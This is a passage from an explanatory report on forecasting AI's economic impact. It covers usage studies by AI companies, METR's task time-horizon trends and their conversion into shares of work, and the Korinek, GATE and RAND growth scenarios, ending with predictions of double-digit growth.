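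The June report added a survey of about 9,700 users but no new growth estimate. Eighty-six percent said AI made them faster, but METR's first trial had shown that programmers could believe this even when AI slowed them down. About 30 percent of the respondents worked in computing, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women.

Another Anthropic study valued agents' work by price instead of time. It compared the tasks in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions with freelance job postings and found that the value of the typical task rose about 25 percent in seven months. This method avoids guessing how long the work would have taken without AI, but it overstates the benefit if the user would never have paid a freelancer to do it.

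All these methods estimate the value of one task at a time, so they can miss what happens when a firm changes how it works. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. If AI lets a firm drop an approval step, the gain may not show up in any conversation with the AI.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft measured

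OpenAI has published a lot about how people use ChatGPT, often in terms of economic value, but most of its figures are counts. A forecaster can't turn these into growth without estimates of what people save or produce. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) reports that at least four million Americans used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start or run a business. This count doesn't measure how many businesses exist because of AI. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier. Their output could have risen by far less, or not at all if those requests replaced ones to smaller models.

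OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) comes closer to an economic estimate, because it includes the value that workers say they get from AI. These are self-reports, as in Anthropic's survey. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries and invites researchers to compare the data with other economic indicators. They could use the data to check which tasks belong in a forecast, or whether productivity rises faster where people use ChatGPT more.

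In 2025, Tomlinson and co-authors at Microsoft developed an "AI applicability score" for occupations. Anthropic cites the score as related to its own measure of how much of a job Claude can do. Such a score measures exposure to AI and does not estimate economic growth.

### The conflict of interest

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the products whose value they are measuring. OpenAI put a link to its sales team beside the download link for its enterprise report. Facebook and Google had paid outside economists for their early forecasts, but Anthropic's employees wrote the conversation study. They used private data and measured it with the company's own product, so outsiders can check less of the work.

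Anthropic has made some of that checking possible. It published the exact instructions it gave Claude, along with task-level data from the Economic Index, and it lowered its estimate about ten weeks after releasing it. It originally reported 1.8 percentage points a year when a lower threshold would have given 5, though the smaller figure is also easier to believe. Outsiders can recalculate the result with different wages, thresholds or success rates, but they can't repeat the central step because it requires the transcripts. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of aggregate usage data.

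National statistics can't yet test the 1.8-point estimate because it assumes universal adoption, and Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms either don't use AI or don't use it intensively. Researchers could test it sooner with a smaller experiment. They could time employees on randomly assigned tasks with and without Claude, including all the time spent checking, and compare the measured savings with Claude's estimates from the transcripts alone.

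## Measures of AI progress as forecasting inputs

Usage records describe the AI models people have now. A forecast for 2035 also needs an estimate of what later models will do, but Anthropic's November 2025 study assumed that models would not improve. The alternative is a five-step method that involves measuring AI's abilities regularly, extending the trend and converting the result into economic output.

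| Step | What the forecaster assumes |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend | Progress continues at a known rate |
| Find the tasks that become feasible | The test tasks resemble paid work |
| Compare costs | AI, including checking its work, costs less than a worker |
| Estimate adoption | Firms take up profitable uses at some rate |
| Calculate output | Workers use the saved time productively |

The first two steps concern capability and the rest concern its use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found that some disagreement about the arrival of very advanced AI comes from confusing capability with use.

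### METR's time horizon

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, which also ran the trials with experienced programmers. It tracks a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take people. The horizon indicates how difficult those tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

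METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), with 170 tasks and 13 models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times, with automatic scoring. For each model, METR fits a curve that can be written as:

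probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent chance of success.

The first results showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January and found that recent progress had been faster.

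| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

On the new tasks, GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's about 3.6 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the plausible range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

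METR added longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

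The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of machine learning problems and found a similar doubling time of five months, but its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

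### From a time horizon to a share of work

To convert a horizon into feasible work, a forecaster has to know how long the economy's tasks are. Suppose 40 percent of paid work consists of computer tasks like METR's. Suppose also that a quarter of this computer work is in tasks of 6 minutes to 1 hour, a quarter in tasks of 1 to 10 hours, a quarter in tasks of 10 to 100 hours and a quarter in tasks of 100 to 1,000 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Then:

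feasible share of computer work = log10(horizon in hours / 0.1) / 4

If a model's 50 percent horizon is 40 hours and its 80 percent horizon is one-fifth of that, or 8 hours, which is about the ratio METR found for earlier models, METR's curve gives the horizons for other success rates.

| Success rate required | Longest feasible task | Feasible share now | A year later, doubling every 4 months | A year later, doubling every 7 months |
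|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 40 hours | 65% | 88% | 78% |
| 80 percent | 8 hours | 48% | 70% | 60% |
| 90 percent | 3.1 hours | 37% | 60% | 50% |
| 99 percent | 12 minutes | 7% | 30% | 20% |

Requiring 99 percent success instead of 50 percent cuts the feasible share from 65 to 7 percent. The share then grows by the same amount in every row, about 23 percentage points a year if the horizon doubles every four months. The 99 percent horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, or 7.7 doublings behind. The stricter requirement therefore delays reaching a given share by 2.6 years at four months per doubling, or 4.5 years at seven. Each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points, so exponential growth in the horizon adds feasible work at a steady rate.

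The success rate a firm needs depends on how easily it can spot failures. Suppose a worker tries AI first and redoes the task by hand if it fails. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, this saves time if:

success rate > checking time / time to do the task by hand

For a task that takes a person eight hours to do and one hour to check, an AI with a 50 percent success rate reduces the average time to five hours, and any success rate above 12.5 percent saves time. If checking takes as long as doing the task, even an AI that always succeeds saves no time.

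A model with a 50 percent success rate overall can still succeed consistently at some tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83 percent of cases, a model either succeeded every time it tried a given task or failed every time. A firm that learns which tasks fall into which group can safely use AI for more work than the 99 percent row suggests.

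In the 80 percent row, feasible work grows from 19 to 28 percent of all paid work within a year at the faster pace. If firms use AI for a quarter of the newly feasible work, save 30 percent of the labor on it, and labor's share of costs is 0.6, the addition to total factor productivity is:

0.09 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.4 percent

An eightfold increase in the horizon thus adds 0.4 percentage points to that year's growth. If firms used AI for only 5 percent of the newly feasible work, the same increase would add 0.08 points. This simple calculation ignores bottlenecks, which would matter more as the savings grew.

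### Tests closer to paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests AI on samples of paid work, so its results don't have to be converted from task length. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other experts compared the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

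Because each task belongs to an occupation, a forecaster can weight the results by wages. But a score of 83 percent doesn't mean that AI can do 83 percent of the work in those occupations. The tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while an employee often has to find out what a client wants or notice that a document is missing. The score also doesn't account for the time someone must spend checking the AI's work before using it, even when that work ties with a professional's.

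METR's tasks have the same limitation. METR compares its human completion times with those of a new hire or a freelancer, because professionals who already know a project would be faster. METR (2026) also warns that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Its November update added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar."

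OpenAI has tested agents on work its own researchers delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), a difference that an average time horizon does not show.

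*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with an extrapolation of METR's trend. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. In the example above, replacing the eight-hour horizon with 12 minutes lowers the feasible share of computer work from 48 to about 8 percent.

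The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from other benchmark scores, and when he compared the same models, the ratio was 33. Critics also pointed out to him that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. But he found that the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and a forecaster can't correct for it by moving the date later by a fixed amount.

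### Whether the trend can continue

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 2025. Since such a curve reaches half its maximum at that point, it implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. They suggested that the arrival of reasoning models had temporarily kept growth exponential after progress in the underlying language models slowed.

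Later models have exceeded that ceiling many times over. But Ge and his co-authors offered the curve to show that the same data could support both a plateau and continued exponential growth, not as a forecast. Anyone extending today's trend to 2035 faces the same problem.

In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian accept that the horizon has grown exponentially but question whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal improvements. Using 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly and found that it hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Among new, longer tasks, difficulty could again level off or rise steeply. They also cite work by Mertens and co-authors, who found that across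 a broad range of economically relevant tasks, the time a task takes a human poorly predicts whether AI succeeds at it. For most of the economy, this is the more serious criticism, because it affects the second step of the chain whatever happens to the trend.

The trend may also depend on how fast companies add computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled the time horizon as the result of training compute and better algorithms. Since researchers need computing power for experiments to improve algorithms, both sources of progress slow when compute growth slows:

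future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, a doubling time of four months becomes eight. Whitfill and his co-authors applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028. They found that AI with a 50 percent chance of completing a month-long task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress toward that milestone falls in the slow period. A slowdown would therefore hurt a firm that needs reliable AI more than one that can tolerate failures.

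The projected dates for a one-month horizon already look too late. A model with a one-week horizon needs about two more doublings to reach a working month (about 167 hours), which would take until mid-2027 at the most recent pace. The proportional relationship between horizons and training compute is more useful than the dates, but the evidence for it is limited. Within two families of models, horizons rose with training compute roughly as predicted, with some leveling off at the high end.

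Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits progress. If AI researchers can partly substitute for more computing power, slower compute growth would delay long horizons by less. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's view that AI probably drove much of the acceleration, though without decisive evidence. OpenAI found in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected the overall pace of research to rise less than either.

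### Falling prices and measured time savings

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Some prices fell much faster than that average. The price of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

A 13-fold annual drop in price is a fall of 92 percent, much faster than the annual halving that Svanberg and co-authors considered in their study of when AI pays for itself. But they counted the full cost of a system, which includes more than running the model. If running a model costs $10 per task and checking the result costs $20, a 13-fold drop in the model's price lowers the total from $30 to about $21, and further drops can't bring it below $20. Spending on AI can also rise while the price of a given level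 of performance falls, because people use better models for more work. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

Researchers can connect model progress to output more directly by giving people models of different strengths and timing their work. In a 2024 experiment by the economist Ali Merali, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. For every tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model, they took 12.3 percent less time. In a later experiment, Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models. Each year of model progress reduced the time for a task by 8 percent. Greater compute accounted for 56 percent of this gain and better algorithms for the rest.

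METR's time horizon grew at least 3.6-fold a year over the same era. Both results can be right, because a model that can attempt much longer tasks may speed up a person's existing task only a little. Merali calculated that continued progress could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over ten years, or 1.8 percentage points a year. The gains were smaller when people used AI for work with several steps and tools, so the experiments do not measure the effect of handing a firm's whole project to an agent.

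Task length also matters in ordinary use. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that Claude's self-rated success rate fell to 50 percent on tasks requiring about 3.5 hours of human work in API records and 19 hours in chat conversations. Chat users can correct Claude and break up long tasks, so the 19-hour figure reflects a person and AI working together.

### GATE, from investment to output

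*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, presents an Epoch AI model by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues that links investment in AI to economic output. In the model, investment buys chips, and better hardware and software increase the useful computation those chips provide. More computation for training lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The computation available for running AI determines how much of that work it does. The resulting output pays for more chips.

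The compute needed to automate every task largely determines the timing of full automation. As a simplified example, suppose full automation requires 10 billion times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, full automation takes about eight years. If it grows fourfold a year, it takes about 17. Nobody has observed full automation, so the required amount is a guess, and raising it a thousandfold makes the forecast date two and a half to five years later at these growth rates.

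With GATE's default settings, growth reaches nearly 30 percent a year by 2035. A GATE co-author has refused to treat that figure as a personal forecast. The scenario assumes, among other things, that investors foresee the returns to automation and spend accordingly, investing many times what companies were actually spending in 2025. GATE includes the costs of expanding investment quickly but leaves out the years that firms may need to reorganize around AI. Users can change the assumptions in an online version, which makes GATE more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting growth in a particular year.

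### Forecasters who expected too little

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September, models had reached 94 percent.

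These results are evidence against forecasts that assume AI will soon stop improving. They also favor forecasters who extended recent trends over those who expected a return to slower progress, although 18 months is a short period and most of the errors could share one cause.

They provide much less evidence about GDP. A mathematics score concerns only the first two steps of the chain. Revenue, which Todd also scored, is better evidence because it shows that customers are paying. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. That is still less than 0.1 percent of world GDP. The benefit to customers could be several times what they pay, or small if they are mostly experimenting, and revenue could be the same in either case. Acemoglu could have underestimated both FrontierMath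 scores and AI companies' sales and still be right about productivity, if firms save little on each task or use AI for few tasks.

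## How agents and reasoning models changed the assumptions

Most economists' forecasts up to 2025 left out the kind of progress that Todd scored. They estimated what firms would gain from the AI available at the time and treated this as a one-time rise in output, spread over about ten years. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) points out that most academic forecasts assume no growth in AI's abilities, citing Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's as examples.

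### The frozen-technology assumption

Acemoglu's exposure ratings and estimates of labor savings describe AI as it was by 2023. In his forecast, firms have ten years to adopt those tools, but the tools don't improve. If a task was too long for a language model in 2023, the forecast includes no gain from AI doing it in 2034. Aghion and Bunel chose higher inputs but also held them fixed.

Some of the forecasts on Cunningham's list allow for AI progress. Arnon let the labor saving grow over time, and in GATE, AI takes over more tasks as computing power grows. There is a practical reason to assume no progress, since a trial can measure only existing tools. Forecasters who do allow for progress often extend its past pace, which can go badly wrong. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes how Robin Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how far the field had come toward human-level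 abilities in 20 years. At the pace they reported, human-level AI was a century or more away.

Cunningham thinks economists disagree about AI mainly because they expect it to improve at different speeds. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this view in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by surveying economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with strong forecasting records and the general public. They asked for growth forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for the probability of each scenario. The experts' growth forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive.

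In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the average economist gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 percent chance, yet the median forecast was for GDP growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected annual growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050. One reason they gave was that power plants, data centers and robotic factories take years to build. Dropping the assumption that technology stays frozen would therefore not settle the dispute by itself.

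### Which inputs agents change

Reasoning models and agents lengthened the tasks that AI can finish, from those that take a person minutes, for GPT-4, to those that take about a week, by late 2026. Forecasts can now include work that a forecaster in 2023 would have considered impossible for AI, if AI does it reliably and cheaply enough.

Agents may also speed up adoption. With a chatbot, a worker has to split up the task, supply the documents and copy the answer to where it is needed. An agent can open the files and operate the software itself, so a firm could hand it a task much as it would to a temporary employee, without first redesigning anyone's job. That would remove some of the delay that firms faced in adopting electricity and computers. But companies told Anthropic that their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing, so agents may speed up the early gains more than the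 large ones.

The most direct change is to the automation share, the fraction of AI-performed work that AI does alone rather than alongside a worker. Korinek and colleagues put it at about half for chats with Claude and three quarters for use through the API, and chose 90 percent to represent a world in which agents are the norm. The current figures probably overstate how much work AI does alone, because they count tasks that users delegate, and someone may still have to check the results.

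Automation has usually come with new work for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were created at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. Agents could widen this gap by taking over many of the new tasks. They could also do research, which would speed up further invention.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues quantified most of these changes in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their task-based model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out advances in robotics. Without AI, GDP in the model grows 2 percent a year.

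The share of tasks AI affects starts at 14 percent in mid-2026, and the share of that work AI does starts at 10 percent. Both then follow S-shaped curves, while the gain per task stays flat or rises in a straight line.

| Value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adoption | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Log gain per task | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
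| Product of the three | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| Automation share | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Multiplying the first three rows together gives about 1, 5 and 24 percent for the three scenarios, and multiplying each result by labor's share of income, 0.6, gives the approximate gain in TFP. The product of the three rows is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, because the affected share is 2.5 times as large, adoption is 3 times as high and the gain per task is 2.7 times as large.

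The range for the affected share comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Even in the extreme scenario, AI can therefore help with only about as much work as people and GPT-4 rated as possible in 2023 with additional software. The scenario is extreme in how much of this work AI actually does by 2030, how much it saves and how rarely it needs a worker.

The modest scenario reaches a GDP gain of 1.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues compare it to Acemoglu's estimate, but he expected a gain of roughly 1 to 1.5 percent to take ten years. They compare the substantial scenario to the high forecasts of 2023. They include the Penn Wharton forecast in that group, although its gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 is smaller and later than the gain in their modest scenario.

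### Why GDP rises more than costs fall

In all three scenarios the GDP gain exceeds the core product. Korinek and colleagues give an approximation that shows why. With their values for the elasticity of substitution (0.5) and labor's share, it becomes:

log GDP gain ≈ p + (1 − n) × v × q − 0.5 × v × p − 0.33 × c

Here p is the core product, q the share of all tasks that AI performs (affected share times adoption), v the automation share, n the number of new tasks per automated task, and c the log rise in the cost of using capital. The table shows the terms in hundredths of a log unit, which are close to percentages when small.

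| Contribution to GDP | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost of tasks done with AI | 1.2 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| Tasks passing from workers to capital | +1.0 | +6.8 | +27.0 |
| Less spending on automated tasks as they get cheaper | −0.3 | −2.0 | −10.8 |
| More expensive capital | −0.3 | −1.5 | −5.6 |
| Total, converted to percent | 1.7% | 9.0% | 41% |
| Result of the full model | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

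The second row accounts for most of the difference. When AI takes over a task, firms need more capital, mainly computers, to perform it, and the worker can do something else. The economy then has nearly the same number of workers and much more equipment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, while TFP is only 13.4 percent higher. The approximation overshoots in this scenario because it works best for small changes and ignores unemployment, which reaches 11.9 percent.

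If AI in the substantial scenario only assisted workers rather than acting as an agent, with the same tasks, adoption and savings, the approximation would give a GDP gain of 5 percent instead of 9. The TFP gain would not change. A forecaster who estimates only TFP, as Acemoglu mainly does, will therefore miss this effect. Agents will change that forecaster's estimate only if they also take on more tasks, spread faster or save more on each task.

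The model's treatment of new tasks is less convincing. A new task gives work back to people but adds no new kind of product, so it reduces the demand for capital and lowers GDP. With one new task for every two automated ones, the gain in the extreme scenario would fall from about 41 percent to about 27 percent. If Cowen is right that new products are an important part of a technology's contribution, new tasks would raise GDP instead of lowering it as they do in the model.

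### Research, capital and demand

Faster research adds little by 2030 because Korinek and colleagues assume that research receives a fixed share of GDP, so AI helps research only by growing the economy and thus the research budget. In the extreme scenario, this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but the gains take decades to build up, and by 2030 the stock is 0.6 percent larger.

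The result depends on leaving out the process that most people worried or excited about agents have in mind, in which better ideas make AI more capable and agents join the research workforce. The model can include the effect of AI improving itself only through the assumed gain per task. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model that lets users change the inputs, acknowledges that more than one outside economist thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

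The supply of capital matters far more by 2030. In the main version, the capital stock grows 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what firms pay to use capital. Korinek and colleagues chose this fairly high response because companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and finance it worldwide. They also tried other values.

| Capital's response to a 1 percent higher price | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
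|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6.4% | 21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 percent (main version) | 8.3% | 32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 percent | 9.1% | 37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% | +30.1% |

Even the main version may overstate growth. The model's capital stock without AI is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so making it 56 percent larger would take additional capital worth almost two years of GDP, or about $65 trillion. Most of that investment would have to come in 2028 and 2029, because the scenarios differ little before then. The substantial scenario requires about $16 trillion. An AI capable of everything in the extreme scenario could arrive on time and still not produce 15 percent growth by 2030, because the economy couldn't quickly build enough equipment to run it.

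The model also assumes that people and firms buy everything the economy can produce. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is about the same as it would be without AI, but cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, and nearly one in five is unemployed. If they cut their spending and other firms responded with layoffs, GDP would fall short of the published figure. The assumption could also make the published figure too low, because the model leaves out the demand created by building data centers.

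### What the public's expectations imply

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and used the answers as inputs. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find jobs.

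The median respondent expected that AI would manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, that people would use it for 40 percent of what it could do, and that about half of that use would be automation. Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results fell between 3 and 19 percent. Anthropic's web page gives 10 percent, which is roughly what the model produces when run on the median answers. The respondents were not asked about growth, so these figures are not the public's growth forecasts.

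The agreement with the substantial scenario also depends on how the researchers converted tasks into a share of work. They counted six tasks out of eight as 71 percent of all knowledge work. When they asked people in cognitive occupations what share of their own working hours AI could handle by 2030, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that figure with the other median answers would lower the estimated GDP gain from about 11 percent to about 4 percent.

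### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared an economy that restricts AI to assisting people with one that lets it replace them. In the first, the "Tool World," AI helps human researchers but never works alone. In the second, the "Agent World," each AI agent counts as an additional worker or researcher at least as productive as a person, and agents become able to multiply themselves at some point between 2026 and 2030. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random.

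| | Average growth, percent a year | Median growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Tool World | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Agent World | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The median gap of 2.6 percentage points describes a typical simulation better than the commonly quoted average of 3.8 points. A few runs with explosive growth pull up the average, and they affect the size of the economy even more. On average, GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times as large in the Agent World as in the Tool World, while the median growth rates imply a ratio of about 1.7. In about 2 percent of runs, the Agent World grows more slowly than the Tool World.

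The gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma varied this number a thousandfold and classed it as highly speculative. The simulations also assume that agents are safe and that displaced workers cause no disruption. Sytsma presents the two worlds as bounds on the possibilities, not as predictions.

The comparison is less informative about the move from chatbots to today's agents than its labels suggest. In the Tool World, AI raises output only by helping researchers. A call center assistant that lets employees handle more customers adds nothing to output there, although gains of that kind make up most other forecasts. Leaving them out widens the gap between the two worlds. Agents in the other world can replace people in every kind of work, which current agents can't do.

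The results of Sytsma's model also depend heavily on how it treats research. In the model, agents join the research workforce directly and can eventually outnumber people. The benefit is small while agents make up less than half of researchers, but where their share exceeds 90 percent, annual growth by 2045 is more than 25 percentage points higher than in the Tool World. The model by Korinek and colleagues excludes such an acceleration by design.

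### Revised forecasts or new scenarios

Agents have not led Acemoglu to revise his forecast, and the well-known changes by other forecasters had different causes. In 2023, before agents were widely used, Goldman Sachs specified when it expected gains from AI. The BIS lowered its assumption in 2026 to match the median of existing studies.

The 2026 scenarios come closest to an agent-driven change in forecasts, because two of their authors had published earlier estimates. Korinek co-wrote the Brookings paper, which estimated a gain of 18 percent, and McCrory co-wrote the conversation study, which estimated 1.8 points a year. The scenarios don't revise those estimates, because they cover a shorter period, measure GDP and have no probabilities attached. Korinek and McCrory moved from estimating the value of existing AI to working out what would follow if AI improved by various amounts.

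That move makes the role of agents visible but the result harder to judge, since almost any outcome will fall between 1.6 and 32.4 percent. According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed the model regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already in the data. National productivity figures won't resolve this disagreement soon. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Imas considers it too early for the effects of agents such as Claude Code to appear in those figures.

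The model's inputs can be tested earlier. At the start of 2028, AI should be doing about 14 percent of the work it can affect in the modest scenario, 19 percent in the substantial one and 25 percent in the extreme one. If surveys then find a figure near 14 percent, that share would have to more than quadruple in two years to reach the extreme scenario's 60 percent.

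## Predictions of double-digit growth and the replies

Anthropic's extreme scenario has the American economy growing 15 percent a year by 2030, but the economists who built it have not said how likely it is. Growth theorists had long treated such rates similarly, as a result of full automation, without saying when that might come. From 2024 onward, people in and around AI companies began to say that annual growth could exceed 10 percent within the next decade. Economists replied in 2026, and some bet their own money.

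### From theory to public predictions

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 work was still theoretical. Cunningham lists their result as growth of 18 percent a year in a scenario where AI reaches AGI. They worked out how AGI would affect output but did not predict that it would arrive.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closer to a forecast in May 2025, when he put future growth at 3 to 5 percent a year. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The New York Times that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year, as Moll and Imas (2026) report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* As reported, he said such growth was possible but gave no probability.

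Other forecasts were higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. In a 2026 post, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase leaves the doubling time unspecified, and two doublings in ten years would require only 15 percent a year. Elon Musk, who endorsed Douglas's post, has also speculated about triple-digit growth by the early 2030s, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*.

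Two Epoch AI researchers, Sevilla and Edelman, made the clearest forecast. In a 2025 podcast, they extended existing AI trends to predict economic growth of 10 percent a year by 2035. They joked that economists would call them insane for going so high and AI researchers for going so low. They also thought AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, within five years. Understanding AI reported such a proof in November 2026.

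Their case for faster growth is weaker than their case for better AI. They argued that if AI companies' revenue doubled every year until 2030, reaching several hundred billion dollars, that alone would double the usual economic growth rate of about 2 percent. A $600 billion rise in revenue in one year would equal about 2 percent of American GDP. But AI companies sell worldwide and import much of their equipment, and their customers may spend less on other things. Growth would rise by the full two points only if customers gained much more than they paid.

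| Prediction | Growth a year | Kind of statement | Economy after 15 years at that rate |
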